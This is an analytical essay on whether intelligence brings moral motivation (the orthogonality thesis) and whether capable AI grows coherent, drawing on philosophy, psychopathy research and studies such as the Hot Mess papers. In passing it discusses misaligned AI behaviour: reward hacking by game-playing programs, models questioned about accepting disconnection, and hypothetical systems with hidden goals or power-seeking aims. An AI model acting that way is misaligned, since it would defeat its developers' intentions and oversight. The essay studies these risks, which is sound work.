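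Even a moral superintelligence might not be safe for humans. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A machine that followed this morality would have reason to convert all available matter, including us, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Whether intelligence would find the moral truth

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends premise 2 in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* (2023). A machine able to take over the world, he argues, would have to know calculus and would know that there cannot be a married bachelor. Nobody discovers such truths by observation, and if general reasoning can reach them, he thinks it should reach moral truths too. He would find it odd if a mind far beyond the best human mathematicians failed to grasp only the moral ones.

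An engineer who gets her calculus wrong may find out when her bridge collapses, but nothing in a paperclip factory breaks because its owner has a false view of the value of human life. He might run into trouble if his workers resented him, but he could fix that by learning what they resent, without asking whether their resentment is justified.

Sharon Street argues that evolution shaped our moral faculties to help us survive and cooperate, so it would seem a remarkable coincidence if our moral beliefs matched independent moral truths. Some realists reply that evolution also shaped the minds that discovered abstract mathematics and physics. This is a fair answer to the claim that evolved minds cannot know moral truths, but it doesn't show that every powerful mind will discover them. An ideally coherent Caligula, who starts with cruel values, could reason for a thousand years and only make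 those values more consistent.

Bostrom offers a different way for premise 2 to fail. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that moral facts exist and that anyone who fully comprehends them is bound to act on them. Even then, an agent could have perfect instrumental rationality but lack another faculty that full comprehension requires. Similarly, someone born without a sense of smell can work out from the date on the bottle that the milk has gone off, perhaps better than other people can, without being disgusted by it.

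A defender could object that Bostrom elsewhere defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which surely include morality. But a system might meet that standard in ethics by writing excellent papers and giving excellent advice. If full comprehension of morality requires more than this, a system that lacks it might not deserve the name "superintelligence", but it could still design weapons and win elections.

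### Whether the truth would move it

The usual counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgements competently but does not care about them at all. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists often cite psychopaths and people with depression. Internalists generally answer that the amoralist isn't making real moral judgements, and that when he calls something "wrong" he means only that other people call it wrong. A criminal does something similar when he tells the judge what she wants to hear, hoping for a shorter sentence.

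Dung points out that this answer turns internalism into a claim about what we should count as a moral judgement, and such a claim cannot predict what a clever machine will do. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the internalist can only say that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

The argument therefore depends on what it means to grasp a moral truth. If it means being able to state the truth, explain it and apply it to new cases, then intelligence may well bring that ability, but it is doubtful that everyone who has the ability will be moved to act. If grasping a truth also requires being moved by it, then everyone who grasps it is moved, but it is doubtful that intelligence is enough to grasp it. Premises 2 and 3 are both plausible only if "grasp" means something different in each.

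Many internalists hold weaker views. Some say that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither. Others are responding to cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), in which a woman spends twenty years helping the sick and the poor, decides that she has done enough, and stops feeling any pull to continue. She still judges that she ought to continue. She isn't depressed, and it is hard to believe that she has forgotten what "ought" means. Internalists can accommodate her by requiring only that her judgement be suitably connected with other judgements that did move her, or that move people around her. This version of internalism is easier to believe, but it is less useful for predicting how any particular agent will act.

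### Some motivation and enough motivation

Few philosophers accept premise 4. According to J. L. Mackie, Plato thought that knowledge of the good would overrule every contrary inclination, and that philosopher-kings who had this knowledge could therefore hold unchecked power. According to the encyclopedia's entry on moral motivation, contemporary philosophers seem to agree in rejecting this view. Internalists accept that a stronger desire can override a moral motive. For example, a man may judge that he ought to phone his mother and feel some inclination to do it, but watch football instead.

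A little algebra shows how much difference this makes. Let $\Delta g$ be what a system would gain for its main goal by doing something wrong, let $\Delta m$ be how wrong the act is, and let $w$ be the weight that the system gives to morality. It does the wrong thing whenever

$$\Delta g > w\,\Delta m.$$

Internalism implies only that $w$ is greater than zero, whereas premise 4 requires $w$ to be large enough in every choice the system will ever face. A machine with a slight distaste for killing might spare someone if killing them would gain it one box of paperclips, but kill them for a galaxy of paperclips.

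*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* suggests that for an ideally rational agent, judging something wrong gives a decisive reason not to make it a final goal. The paper also offers an alternative in which the judgment provides a motivation that other motivations could outweigh, and acknowledges that this would not guarantee moral conduct. But someone can have a decisive reason to do something without being sufficiently motivated to do it, just as a smoker with a bad chest may have a decisive reason to stop and still light another cigarette.

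Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a fully rational AI would differ from the smoker because it would not suffer from weakness of will, as most people do. Bostrom suggests that a strong enough desire could override any motivation an agent gets from its moral beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans have overcome instinctive aversions by reflecting on them, so a machine that had always wanted paperclips might also discover, perhaps on first feeling pleasure, that something else was more worth having.

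This is possible, and he gives the orthogonality thesis only about even odds. But he defines a "fully rational" agent as one that responds correctly to every reason there is, including moral reasons, so such an agent would of course be good. Developers who built an excellent planner would not necessarily have built such an agent.

### Müller and Cannon against Häggström

Müller and Cannon put less weight on motivation and more on the ability to reflect. They imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual stories, such a machine realises that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Human players have such thoughts, as when an adult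 decides to let a small child win at chess. Müller and Cannon therefore say that the case for AI risk relies on two different senses of "intelligence".

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but denies that it would have to conclude so. Greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, and the claim may be false in the machine's sense of "bad". To a machine that cares only about Go, "bad" might mean "leading to fewer victories", and in that sense killing everyone is not bad in itself. If "bad" means "causing suffering", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and still do it.

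The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow view and start preserving ecosystems. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never really been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, a superintelligence cannot have such a goal.

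Häggström has the stronger argument in the dispute about the two senses of intelligence. Müller and Cannon's general, who can redefine the whole battle, may still want to conquer his neighbours. Müller and Cannon observe that humans sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them, but this does not show that reflection reliably improves goals. They also wonder whether a superintelligence without moral motivation would be dangerous, since it might lack motivation altogether. But burglars lack some moral motivation and are still motivated to act.

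However, Häggström says it is an open question how much a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and that the answer may depend on its design. His reply therefore doesn't show how often powerful machines would keep bad goals.

Dung approaches this question through reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to earn a numerical reward. They can choose almost any reward, and the system can become very good at earning it. Some game-playing programs have found ways to collect points forever by going round in circles instead of playing the game as their developers intended. If the reward fixes the goal, then skill and goals are at least somewhat independent in these systems. Dung leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. Perhaps only some rewards can produce abilities that broad, and those rewards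 might rule out some goals.

### Education and moral improvement

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but he denies that one would be likely to turn out that way. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working at OpenAI, he says he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that intelligence and goals may point in quite different directions without being at right angles.

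Aaronson argues from education. If knowledge only made people better at getting what they already wanted, we should want everyone who does not share our values to stay ignorant, and few of us do. Aaronson admits that the world would be better if A. Q. Khan, who developed Pakistan's nuclear weapons and sold the technology abroad, had never learned how to make them. But he believes that on the whole education has improved people's goals, and he credits it with widening our sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. Some brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but something usually had to happen to separate their intelligence from their goals.

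As Dung reports his view, the philosopher Peter Railton holds that learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on the same capacities as learning to respond to what matters for knowledge, so the two might develop together. If so, removing a system's moral sensitivity might damage its ability to solve problems. Dung replies that Railton's argument is about moral ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. This is true, but such damage could still limit how powerful an amoral system becomes.

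Aaronson's point is good evidence about humans but weaker evidence about machines, because education has so far worked on people who already feel some sympathy. An externalist such as David Brink can say that sympathy is a deep and widespread feature of human psychology. A person who reads a slave's memoir learns that someone is suffering, and she already dislikes suffering. A machine might learn a great deal about slavery from the same memoir without changing its goals.

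In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published a test of a small part of the hypothesis that college makes students more ethical. They assigned 1,332 students in philosophy classes to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then checked campus restaurant receipts. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of larger purchases that contained it fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among the others. The researchers had receipts for only 495 of the students and could not tell which part of the teaching made the difference, but an hour or so of moral argument seems to have changed what some students bought.

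### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is the human case philosophers cite most often. Psychopaths are callous and manipulative, feel little remorse, and tend to be impulsive. Researchers usually study them in prisons and secure hospitals, using a checklist of twenty traits the psychologist Robert Hare developed.

Much of the evidence about psychopaths' moral knowledge comes from a test that grew out of the psychologist Elliot Turiel's work. The test asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher permitted it, but that hitting another child would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes Turiel's influence on philosophers, some of whom have used the distinction to argue about whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do.

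In 1995, James Blair gave the test to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths insisted that even breaches of convention would be wrong whatever the authorities said, although Blair had expected them to treat moral wrongs as breaches of convention. He suggested that they answered this way to look reformed. They were also less likely than the other patients to mention harm to the victim when they explained why an act was wrong.

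Blair's result leaves unclear whether the psychopaths could not tell moral from conventional violations or were trying too hard to give good answers. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl addressed this in 2012 by telling 109 prisoners in advance that half the acts on a list were moral violations and half were conventional ones, so calling everything seriously wrong would no longer help. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

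Similarly, a 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found only a small association between psychopathic traits and how people answer moral questions. The test itself is also a doubtful measure of moral understanding. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and their colleagues found that ordinary adults sometimes think the wrongness of a harmful act, such as whipping a sailor, depends on the customs of the time.

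This evidence does not settle whether psychopaths fully grasp moral claims. Clinicians have long said that they know the words but not the music, and an internalist will say that anyone unmoved by a moral claim has not understood it. No sorting test can refute the internalist. But the four-premise argument has a problem on either view. If psychopaths grasp that cruelty is wrong and feel nothing, premise 3 is false. If they do not grasp it, then a person of normal intelligence can lack moral understanding, and premise 2 needs a further reason to think that greater intelligence would provide it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that clever people also disagree about other philosophical questions that a superintelligence would presumably settle. This is a fair reason for caution in extrapolating from prisoners to superintelligences, but it is no reason to expect that a superintelligence would gain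 moral understanding along with its other answers.

### Whether lacking moral motivation helps people gain power

In a 2019 meta-analysis of 92 samples, Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé tested the popular idea that psychopaths do well in business and politics because they lack restraint. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Both associations were weak. The traits seemed to help men a little, while people judged women who had them more harshly.

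This evidence does not show that psychopaths are natural rulers or that psychopathic traits are much of an obstacle. The samples consist mostly of ordinary people who differ in how callous or impulsive they are, so they provide little evidence about the rare person who is extremely callous and also patient. Studies of prisoners leave out anyone who never got caught.

Brain injuries show more clearly how a loss of moral motivation can come with a loss of power. In 2003, Adina Roskies argued against internalism by citing patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes them as having normal intelligence and making normal moral judgements, but failing to act on those judgements. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged pictures, which she takes as a sign that they are not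 motivated. Her critics reply that the patients may be motivated, or may have lost the concepts that real moral judgement requires.

The best-known of these patients, known as EVR, was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a brain tumour in the 1970s. Afterwards he still had a high IQ and could reason well about moral dilemmas, but he put his savings into a bad business partnership, went bankrupt, lost a series of jobs and divorced twice. He could say what a sensible person would do but failed to act on it, even when only his own interests were at stake.

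EVR's case gives Railton some support, because EVR's moral and prudential judgements seem to have depended on the same connection to his conduct. A system damaged in this way would not be much of a threat. But the case doesn't show that moral and prudential judgement always fail together, since a fraudster can be dishonest and still plan prudently for his retirement.

### Professional ethicists

Moral philosophers have a great deal of moral knowledge of a certain kind, and they are not thought to have brain damage. In 2014, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey of American professors that compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They asked about topics such as voting, giving to charity, calling one's mother and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against records of behaviour.

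| Professors | Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad | Had eaten it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other departments | 19% | 45% |

Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to say that eating meat was bad. The difference in what they had eaten was much smaller and not statistically significant. Ethicists also behaved about as well as everyone else on the other questions. Schwitzgebel had earlier found that specialised ethics books were about 50% more likely to be missing from academic libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

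Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. They again found that ethicists behaved no better on most questions, with the exception of eating meat. The German-speaking ethicists were more likely to disapprove of it and reported eating less meat.

These surveys cannot show that moral reflection has no effect, since nobody knows how the same people would have behaved in another profession. Perhaps people who find it hard to be good are drawn to ethics. The failings are also small. An ethicist who eats pork although he thinks it is wrong probably feels at least a little guilty, so his case is compatible with internalism. But it is an ordinary counterexample to premise 4, because someone can know the arguments for an obligation better than almost anyone else, accept them, and still not act on them.

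### The educated perpetrators

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met in a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of the Jews of Europe. Eight of them had doctorates, mostly in law. They discussed definitions, transport and each ministry's responsibilities. A competent civil service then helped carry out the plan.

Aaronson anticipates this kind of example, saying that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly mediocrities who resented their better colleagues, and that Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few first-rate exceptions. In a summary of his paper, Dung also grants that few great scientists supported the regime. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jews whom the government had dismissed from their jobs, so their departure shows little about whether intelligence produces good values. The men at Wannsee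 also only had to be able to draft a regulation and get the railways to cooperate, which did not require first-rate minds.

Aaronson also treats the war as a test of the orthogonality thesis on the scale of civilisations. He says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the cleverer people. He is partly right, since refugees from fascism did important work on the atomic bomb, and bad aims can weaken a country by driving such people away. But the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting, and Germany had already murdered about six million Jews by the time it lost.

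Wannsee is weaker evidence that people can know what is right and ignore it. The minutes use the word "evacuation" to the east, which suggests that the men who wrote them knew how other people would judge the plan, but does not show that they shared that judgement. One participant, Friedrich Wilhelm Kritzinger, said after the war that he was ashamed of the regime's crimes. Some of the others seem to have believed in what they were doing. If so, they lacked moral knowledge, and neither a doctorate in law nor the ability to organise an operation across a continent had given it to them.

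## Inconsistent preferences and erratic behaviour

The officials at Wannsee had monstrous aims, but their plans were coherent. It is harder to see how a system with conflicting preferences could accomplish much, because it might keep undoing its own work. Some writers on AI conclude that any very capable system will have eliminated such conflicts. Others expect capable systems to remain inconsistent, and think this makes them less dangerous.

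### What coherence requires

Coherence is the consistency among a system's preferences and choices that expected utility theory requires. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out these axioms.

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
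- Transitivity: if it likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, it likes tea at least as much as cocoa.
- Continuity: if it prefers a holiday to a quiet weekend, and a quiet weekend to a broken leg, it will risk the broken leg for the holiday when the risk is small enough, and stay at home when the risk is large enough.
- Independence: if it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin toss between tea and cocoa to a coin toss between coffee and cocoa.

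The axioms do not restrict what an agent may want. Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula satisfies all four, while a kind man who can't compare two charities may violate completeness.

### The money pump

The usual argument for the axioms is that an agent who violates them will pay and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, which violates transitivity. It starts with A and will pay 1 unit each time it can swap what it has for something it prefers.

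1. A trader offers B in exchange for A and 1 unit. The agent prefers B, so it accepts.
2. The trader offers C in exchange for B and 1 unit. The agent prefers C, so it accepts.
3. The trader offers A in exchange for C and 1 unit. The agent prefers A, so it accepts.

The agent now has A again and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Whether this makes the agent any less powerful depends on how much it loses. If the price of a swap is $p$, the trader completes $n$ cycles a day, and the agent's daily income is $Y$, the agent loses a share of its income equal to

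$$\frac{3pn}{Y}.$$

An agent that earns 1,000,000 units a day and pays 1 unit a swap loses 300 units a day over 100 three-swap cycles, or 0.03% of its income. Shops commonly lose a larger share to card fees. To take the agent's whole income in the same number of cycles, the trader would have to charge about 3,333 units a swap, and the agent's preferences may not be strong enough for it to pay that much.

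A money pump also requires a trader who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them, has the necessary goods and can keep making offers. Bales points out, for example, that only someone with access to a rare mineral can exploit an agent's circular preferences about it.

The simple pump works only on an agent that does not look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers are coming can foresee that once it has C, it will pay to get A back. Buying C would therefore mean paying 3 units in total to end up where it started. It would rather have B for 1 unit, so it stops after the first swap. Philosophers have designed more complex pumps for agents that know every offer in advance, and Johan Gustafsson defends several of them in a 2022 book.

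Inconsistency can also be expensive when nobody exploits it. A chief executive who keeps reversing his hiring policy pays to recruit staff and then pays to make them redundant. He probably loses more this way than he would to a trader who exploited his inconsistent preferences.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to remove inconsistencies in their own preferences unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency. He argued that a self-improving system would try to clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome.

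Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of a talk by Omohundro, gives the example of a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. Each time the program acts, it has to choose between the games, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides. Omohundro adds that a system without a utility function has "vulnerabilities" that cause it to lose resources for no benefit. Since almost any goal takes resources, almost any system would have a reason to fix these vulnerabilities.

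If he is right, a powerful system with inconsistent preferences will not stay inconsistent for long.

Bales identifies and rejects three premises in arguments of this kind: that violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to a money pump, that advanced AI will not be vulnerable to money pumps, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

He disputes the claim about the axioms by pointing out that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent will not accept any risk of a broken leg, however small, for the sake of a holiday. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of breaking its leg, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be a strange way to spend money, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it is not bound to lose. An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might behave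 like this.

Bales's objection to the claim that advanced AI will avoid money pumps matters most for the question of power. He doubts that eliminating exploitable preferences would be worth the trouble, even though developers will work hard to make AI competent. An agent loses nothing to a money pump that nobody operates, and anyone who wants to take advantage of an AI has other ways to do it. Fraudsters lie to their victims, investors profit from knowing more than other people, and states threaten to invade. These methods work just as well on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences.

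Becoming coherent also has drawbacks. The same effort could go into teaching the agent about finance, which might prevent more losses than coherence would. Calculating expected utility exactly is intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail, although it could approximate the calculation. The agent may also dislike the result. Suppose the agent in the money pump, which prefers A to C, designs a successor and makes its preferences transitive by having it prefer C to A. The successor will pay to exchange A for C, which the original agent considers a change for the worse.

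Bales adds that companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences.

He objects to the last premise because expected utility theory fits any behaviour if nobody restricts what the agent might want. The agent that paid 3 units to get A back may have wanted B at nine o'clock, C at ten and A at eleven, in which case it got what it wanted each time. We can call its behaviour inconsistent only if we assume that what it wants does not depend on the time.

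Bales thinks a weaker version of the argument is still sound. The risk of exploitation pushes AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations they meet often and where someone is likely to exploit them. This seems right. It explains why a successful trading program would not keep buying back the same shares at a loss, but it gives us little reason to expect the program to have coherent preferences about things it doesn't trade, such as fruit.

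### Whether there are any coherence theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) makes a more basic objection. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that mathematical theorems support Omohundro's conclusion by showing that any agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility theory is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way. Thornley looked up the theorems and found that none of them shows this.

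| Result | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Expected utility theory fits an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | It does not mention losses or dominated strategies |
| Savage's theorem | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It does not mention losses or dominated strategies |
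| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They put no limits on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It does not mention preferences or losses |
| The complete class theorem | No other policy strictly dominates an agent's policy if and only if that policy maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

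Money pumps connect inconsistency with losses, but they depend on assumptions that might be false, so EJT does not count them as theorems. He focuses on the assumptions behind the money pump for completeness.

Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album you lost years ago, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of money would make you prefer that pot. But you might still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. EJT calls this a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out.

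A trader could try to exploit the gap. You start with the egg and a dollar, and he offers you the album for both. You have no preference either way, so you might accept. He then offers you the egg alone for the album, and you might accept that too. If you do, you end up with the egg but have lost a dollar.

However, you don't have to make both swaps. You could follow a policy of never choosing something you like less than an option you have already turned down. Once you had given up the egg and the dollar, you would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. EJT shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy never requires the agent to choose something it likes less, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

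EJT's policy depends on transitivity. In the earlier example, the agent has given up A and then B, and must now choose between keeping C and buying A back. The policy forbids keeping C because the agent gave up A, which it prefers to C. It also forbids buying A back because the agent gave up B, which it prefers to A. So the policy protects agents that cannot compare some options, but not agents whose preferences are circular.

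He also thinks Omohundro's derivation of expected utility theory overlooks completeness and continuity. Bales is less sure about completeness and suspects that the money pump for it succeeds when the aim is only to predict what an AI will do.

One reader complained that EJT's title is misleading because there are theorems about coherent agents. The reader also thought the dispute mattered little, since an extremely powerful AI could violate the axioms only in some trivial case that never came up. EJT replied that he was disputing a different claim, which is that every agent who violates the axioms would follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

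EJT seems right about the mathematics. The reader is also right about trivial cases, but this does not help Omohundro, because if some violations make no practical difference, a system can become extremely powerful without correcting them.

### The hot mess survey

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tried to find out how intelligence and coherence are related in real entities. He suspected that "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess", meaning that smarter entities tend to behave less coherently.

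He recruited 14 acquaintances, all of whom had or were working towards a PhD. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, with 60 entries in total. Five people then ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entries on both qualities.

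One group judged the intelligence of various living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models, and another group judged their coherence. In all three categories, those judged more intelligent were generally judged less coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and acknowledges that the people ranking coherence disagreed widely. They may also have judged an animal to be less coherent when they understood less of what it was doing. A crow, for example, may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because more of its behaviour needs explaining.

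The question was also ambiguous because it covered both how well a single fixed utility function could explain something's behaviour and how far that behaviour undermined itself. The behaviour of a doctor who looks after her patients, brings up three children and sings in a choir is hard to explain with a simple goal, but it doesn't necessarily undermine itself.

Even if the ranking is accurate, less coherent systems may still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effective capability is roughly

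$$\text{effective capability}=\text{total capability}\times\text{share applied coherently}.$$

A system with a capability of 100 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 80. A system with a capability of 1,000 that loses 70% of it to erratic behaviour still has an effective capability of 300, nearly four times as much.

### Measuring erratic errors in language models

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements rather than people's impressions. They gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and separated errors due to a constant tendency from those that varied between attempts.

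A pupil who always says that Sydney is the capital of Australia has the first problem, which statisticians call bias. One who says Sydney, then Melbourne, then Canberra has the second, which they call variance. For suitable measures of error,

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}.$$

Hägele and colleagues define a model's error-incoherence over a set of questions $q_i$ as the share of its total error that comes from variance:

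$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i\text{Error}(q_i)}.$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from variation between attempts.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions and repairs to real software, which the researchers checked with automated tests. They also asked the models about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. In one of the most erratic cases, Sonnet 4 changed its answer to a question about being disconnected in almost every attempt.

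The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This may be partly because harder questions make models reason for longer. However, even among attempts at the same question, those in which a model happened to reason for longer than usual had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate on average.

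By contrast, telling the models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model tested except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore sometimes be a result of incoherence rather than its cause.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, and their errors on easy general-knowledge questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 did not show the increase on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

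The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

### What the measure leaves out

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even when a developer replaces a weak model with one that is much better in every respect.

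| | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| New model | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

The new model has a tenth of the old one's error and less than a third of its variance, but its error-incoherence is three times as high because its bias has fallen proportionally more than its variance.

Averaging several attempts can reduce the variance. If the developer averages ten independent answers from the new model, the variance falls to 0.003, the total error to 0.013 and the error-incoherence to about 0.23. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging works this way with o4-mini, but they note that it is often impractical in the real world, where an AI's actions may be irreversible.

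The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's measure of incoherence provides little evidence about whether a model is pursuing a goal. By this measure, a model with tiny, almost entirely random errors would be almost completely incoherent, which should reassure nobody, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent. The essay also objects to drawing conclusions from the experiment with small models, which missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else.

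A reader of the essay added that the best strategy is sometimes random. A good player of rock-paper-scissors varies her moves so that her opponent can't predict them. A researcher who looked only at how much her moves varied might conclude that she didn't know what she was doing.

Another reader defended the paper, arguing that an AI with excellent planning abilities and a fixed but wrong goal should usually fail in a consistent direction. If highly capable models make mostly random mistakes, that is some evidence that they do not have such goals. The inference is reasonable but weak, because most of the tests could not reveal a wrong goal. An AI with a hidden goal of accumulating money might still make ordinary, random mistakes in chemistry.

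One of the researchers replied to the essay and conceded part of the criticism, saying that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team had not studied how many errors the models made, or whether the errors within a single attempt were related. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

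Hägele and colleagues think that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also warn that AI could consistently pursue a badly chosen goal if developers train it to do so.

The power plant example illustrates how a system can have a large effect without any consistent aim. But the AI in the story is powerful because someone put it in charge of a reactor, so it did not need to carry out a long plan of its own to gain that position.

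### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) examines a kind of coherence much closer to the one in expected utility theory. The researchers asked language models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then tested whether a single utility function could account for the choices. They found that more capable models appear to form "increasingly coherent value structures".

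This is evidence against the idea that intelligence generally makes preferences less consistent. It does not contradict Hägele and colleagues, because a model could have consistent preferences and still make erratic mistakes, just as someone with settled tastes in music can play the piano differently every time.

However, the evidence concerns stated preferences. A model that consistently says it prefers one outcome to another may not act on that preference when carrying out a task. A forced choice between two outcomes may also miss the preferential gaps that EJT describes. A person forced to choose between the egg and the album will choose one, but this does not show that she can compare them.

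If the trend continues and carries over to behaviour, fewer powerful models will have inconsistent preferences. Anyone who knew a model's preferences could then predict its behaviour more easily. Whether the model would be safer depends on what it prefers, since preferences can be both coherent and cruel, as in the hypothetical case of an ideally coherent Caligula.

### Whether incoherence makes a system less dangerous

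*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* endorses an earlier reply to Sohl-Dickstein by the writer Gwern, who argues that coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to do great harm to weaker ones.

He rewrites Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the perspective of amoebas. Humans are inconsistent and keep changing their minds, so an amoeba might conclude that they are unlikely to pursue any goal that threatens amoebas. But people constantly kill amoebas, usually without knowing it, by washing their hands and pouring bleach down the drain.

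Coherence does not protect the weaker party either. A thermostat controls temperature with perfect consistency, but a careless person can still knock it off the wall. Gwern also mentions the US Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence even though its laws bind the people who ranked it.

Incoherence would make powerful systems safer only if it increased fast enough to cancel out their growing capability. In Sohl-Dickstein's formula, a system with a capability of 100 and a coherent share of 80% has an effective capability of 80. If its capability grows tenfold, its coherent share has to fall below 8% for its effective capability to drop below 80. The survey contains only rankings, so it cannot show whether anything like this happens.

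Gwern adds that estimates of power may already take incoherence into account. For example, an estimate of a company's power based on its achievements already includes the effects of arguments between its departments.

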